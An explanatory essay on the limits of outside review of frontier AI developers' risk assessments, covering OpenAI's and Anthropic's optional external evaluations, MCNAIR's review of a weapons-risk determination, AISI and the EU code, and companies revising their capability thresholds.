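In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for biology and cybersecurity reported to its head of safety (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Even if OpenAI's account is correct, outsiders had to rely on press reports and a company statement to learn who was assessing its models.

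Developers sometimes reach conclusions that cost them money. OpenAI, for example, designated Astra Critical and delayed parts of its development. Companies also know their models best and can test them without safeguards. But outsiders see only the decisions that companies announce, so they can't tell how often a doubtful result led to no action.

Outside review is meant to address this, but much of it is still optional. OpenAI's framework provides for independent evaluation when the company thinks a release warrants it and evaluators are "available and feasible". Anthropic must obtain a full external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. A model that crossed only a weapons threshold would not trigger the requirement.

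The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. The blogger thezvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August report, and argued that it should at least do so next time. Anthropic separately commissions an outside check about once a year of whether it followed its procedures, but this does not assess whether its conclusions were right.

When Anthropic does arrange a full review, its rules are fairly strong. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company, they see almost everything, and Anthropic asks them to publish their findings within 30 days. They can criticise its conclusions and its reasons for withholding information. By contrast, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* had only public evidence about Claude Mythos 5.1. It pointed out that the newest automated test MCNAIR knew of for the novel-weapons threshold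 dated from May 2026, before Mythos 5 came out, but MCNAIR could not examine the unpublished results.

Public institutions such as AISI offer another check, but AISI has no legal power to block a release. The EU code often requires independent evaluators, but it exempts models similar to ones already judged safe and companies that can't find a qualified evaluator. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called on governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can evaluate models before release and support independent assessments.

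Evaluators also need to look at the thresholds, because companies can rewrite them. Anthropic revised its novel-weapons threshold in May 2026, saying that the new wording better reflected the threat that concerned it. The next month it released Mythos 5, which it judged to be below the revised threshold. Nothing published suggests that the revision changed the outcome. Anthropic makes earlier versions available, so evaluators can check whether the model would also have fallen below the old threshold.
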